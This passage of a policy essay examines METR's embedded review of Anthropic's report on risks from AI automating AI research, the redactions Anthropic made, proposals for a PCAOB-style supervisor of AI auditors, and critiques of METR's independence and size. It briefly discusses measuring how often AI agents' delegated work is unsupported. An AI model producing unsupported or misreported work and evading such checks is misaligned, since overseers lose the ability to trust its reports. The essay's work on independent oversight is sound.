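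The other section concerned the risks of AI automating AI research. A few METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They did not try the unreleased models, so they were still re-examining Anthropic's tests rather than repeating them.

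The result was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The disagreement is partly about how Anthropic described its evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a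 factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's best estimate was below two, which supported its public statement in a narrow sense but did not support the confidence that readers would naturally take from the wording. The test for delegated work should catch this kind of deficiency, which nobody could have found from the public version alone. METR's split verdict is more informative than a pass or a fail, because the evidence was good enough for one conclusion and doubtful for the other.

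#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November review. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR says the review describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

METR's companion study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI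 developers." Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic's reason may well be sincere, but the company under inspection should not be the only judge of what the public can see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) is glad that Anthropic allowed the investigation and suggests that Congress should ask for the full report. Alternatively, someone independent of both sides could rule on each redaction, as the SEC does when an audit firm disputes a PCAOB finding.

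METR's rules are better than the PCAOB's in one respect. METR's readers know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters, but readers of a new PCAOB report cannot tell whether inspectors criticised the firm's quality controls.

The PCAOB can compel an audit firm to hand over its files. METR's powers are much weaker. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and Bot Mutiny reports that midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

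### Proposals for an auditor of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to use confidential information to verify what the leading AI companies claim about safety and security. They propose four levels of assurance, the lowest of which corresponds to the best current practice. The highest would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company, which Brundage and colleagues consider impossible with present methods.

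They also want governments to set up a "PCAOB-style" body to supervise the auditors. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could fine auditors or take away their accreditation. It might check an audit's quality by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access, which is more thorough than anything the PCAOB does. Repeating audits would show how often two competent auditors reach different conclusions. It would also give a second group of outsiders access to a company's most sensitive information, which the company is likely to resist.

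The proposed body would have several sources of funding, and its board would include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove board members. This would make the body harder for one country's politicians to threaten than the PCAOB, which the House of Representatives voted to abolish in 2025.

The proposal is mainly about companies' safety practices, and its audits might not show how often an agent's memos are unsupported. But it also covers the risk of harm from unreliable AI systems, so a deficiency rate from re-inspected tasks would be useful evidence for such an audit.

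Some companies have begun to invite outsiders in voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. It has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six-person METR team can publish its conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require some redactions, and quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as cautioning that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

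Gyges (2026) harshly criticizes the plan in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluding that METR is not one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot send its supervisors away, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. It takes no payment from the companies it evaluates but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges considers valuable enough to count as payment.

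The objection about access looks right. METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and no inspector should have to weigh criticism against access. The record on independence is more mixed. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold less than two months after Gyges wrote, which an evaluator beholden to Anthropic would probably not have done. It also disclosed that a member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. These are good signs, but they depend on METR's own standards, whereas the law requires audit firms to be independent and PCAOB inspectors check that they are.

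Gyges also thinks METR is far too small, with about 35 employees to watch a company of thousands. Having so few people is a serious problem for supervising everything a developer does, but it matters much less for measuring the quality of delegated work, because the sample needed for a given margin of error hardly depends on the number of tasks. If inspectors find no deficiencies in 299 random tasks, the upper bound on the deficiency rate is 1% whether the agents completed 10,000 tasks or 10 million. At three hours each, the 200 inspections in the earlier example would take 600 hours a quarter, a little more than one person's full-time work.
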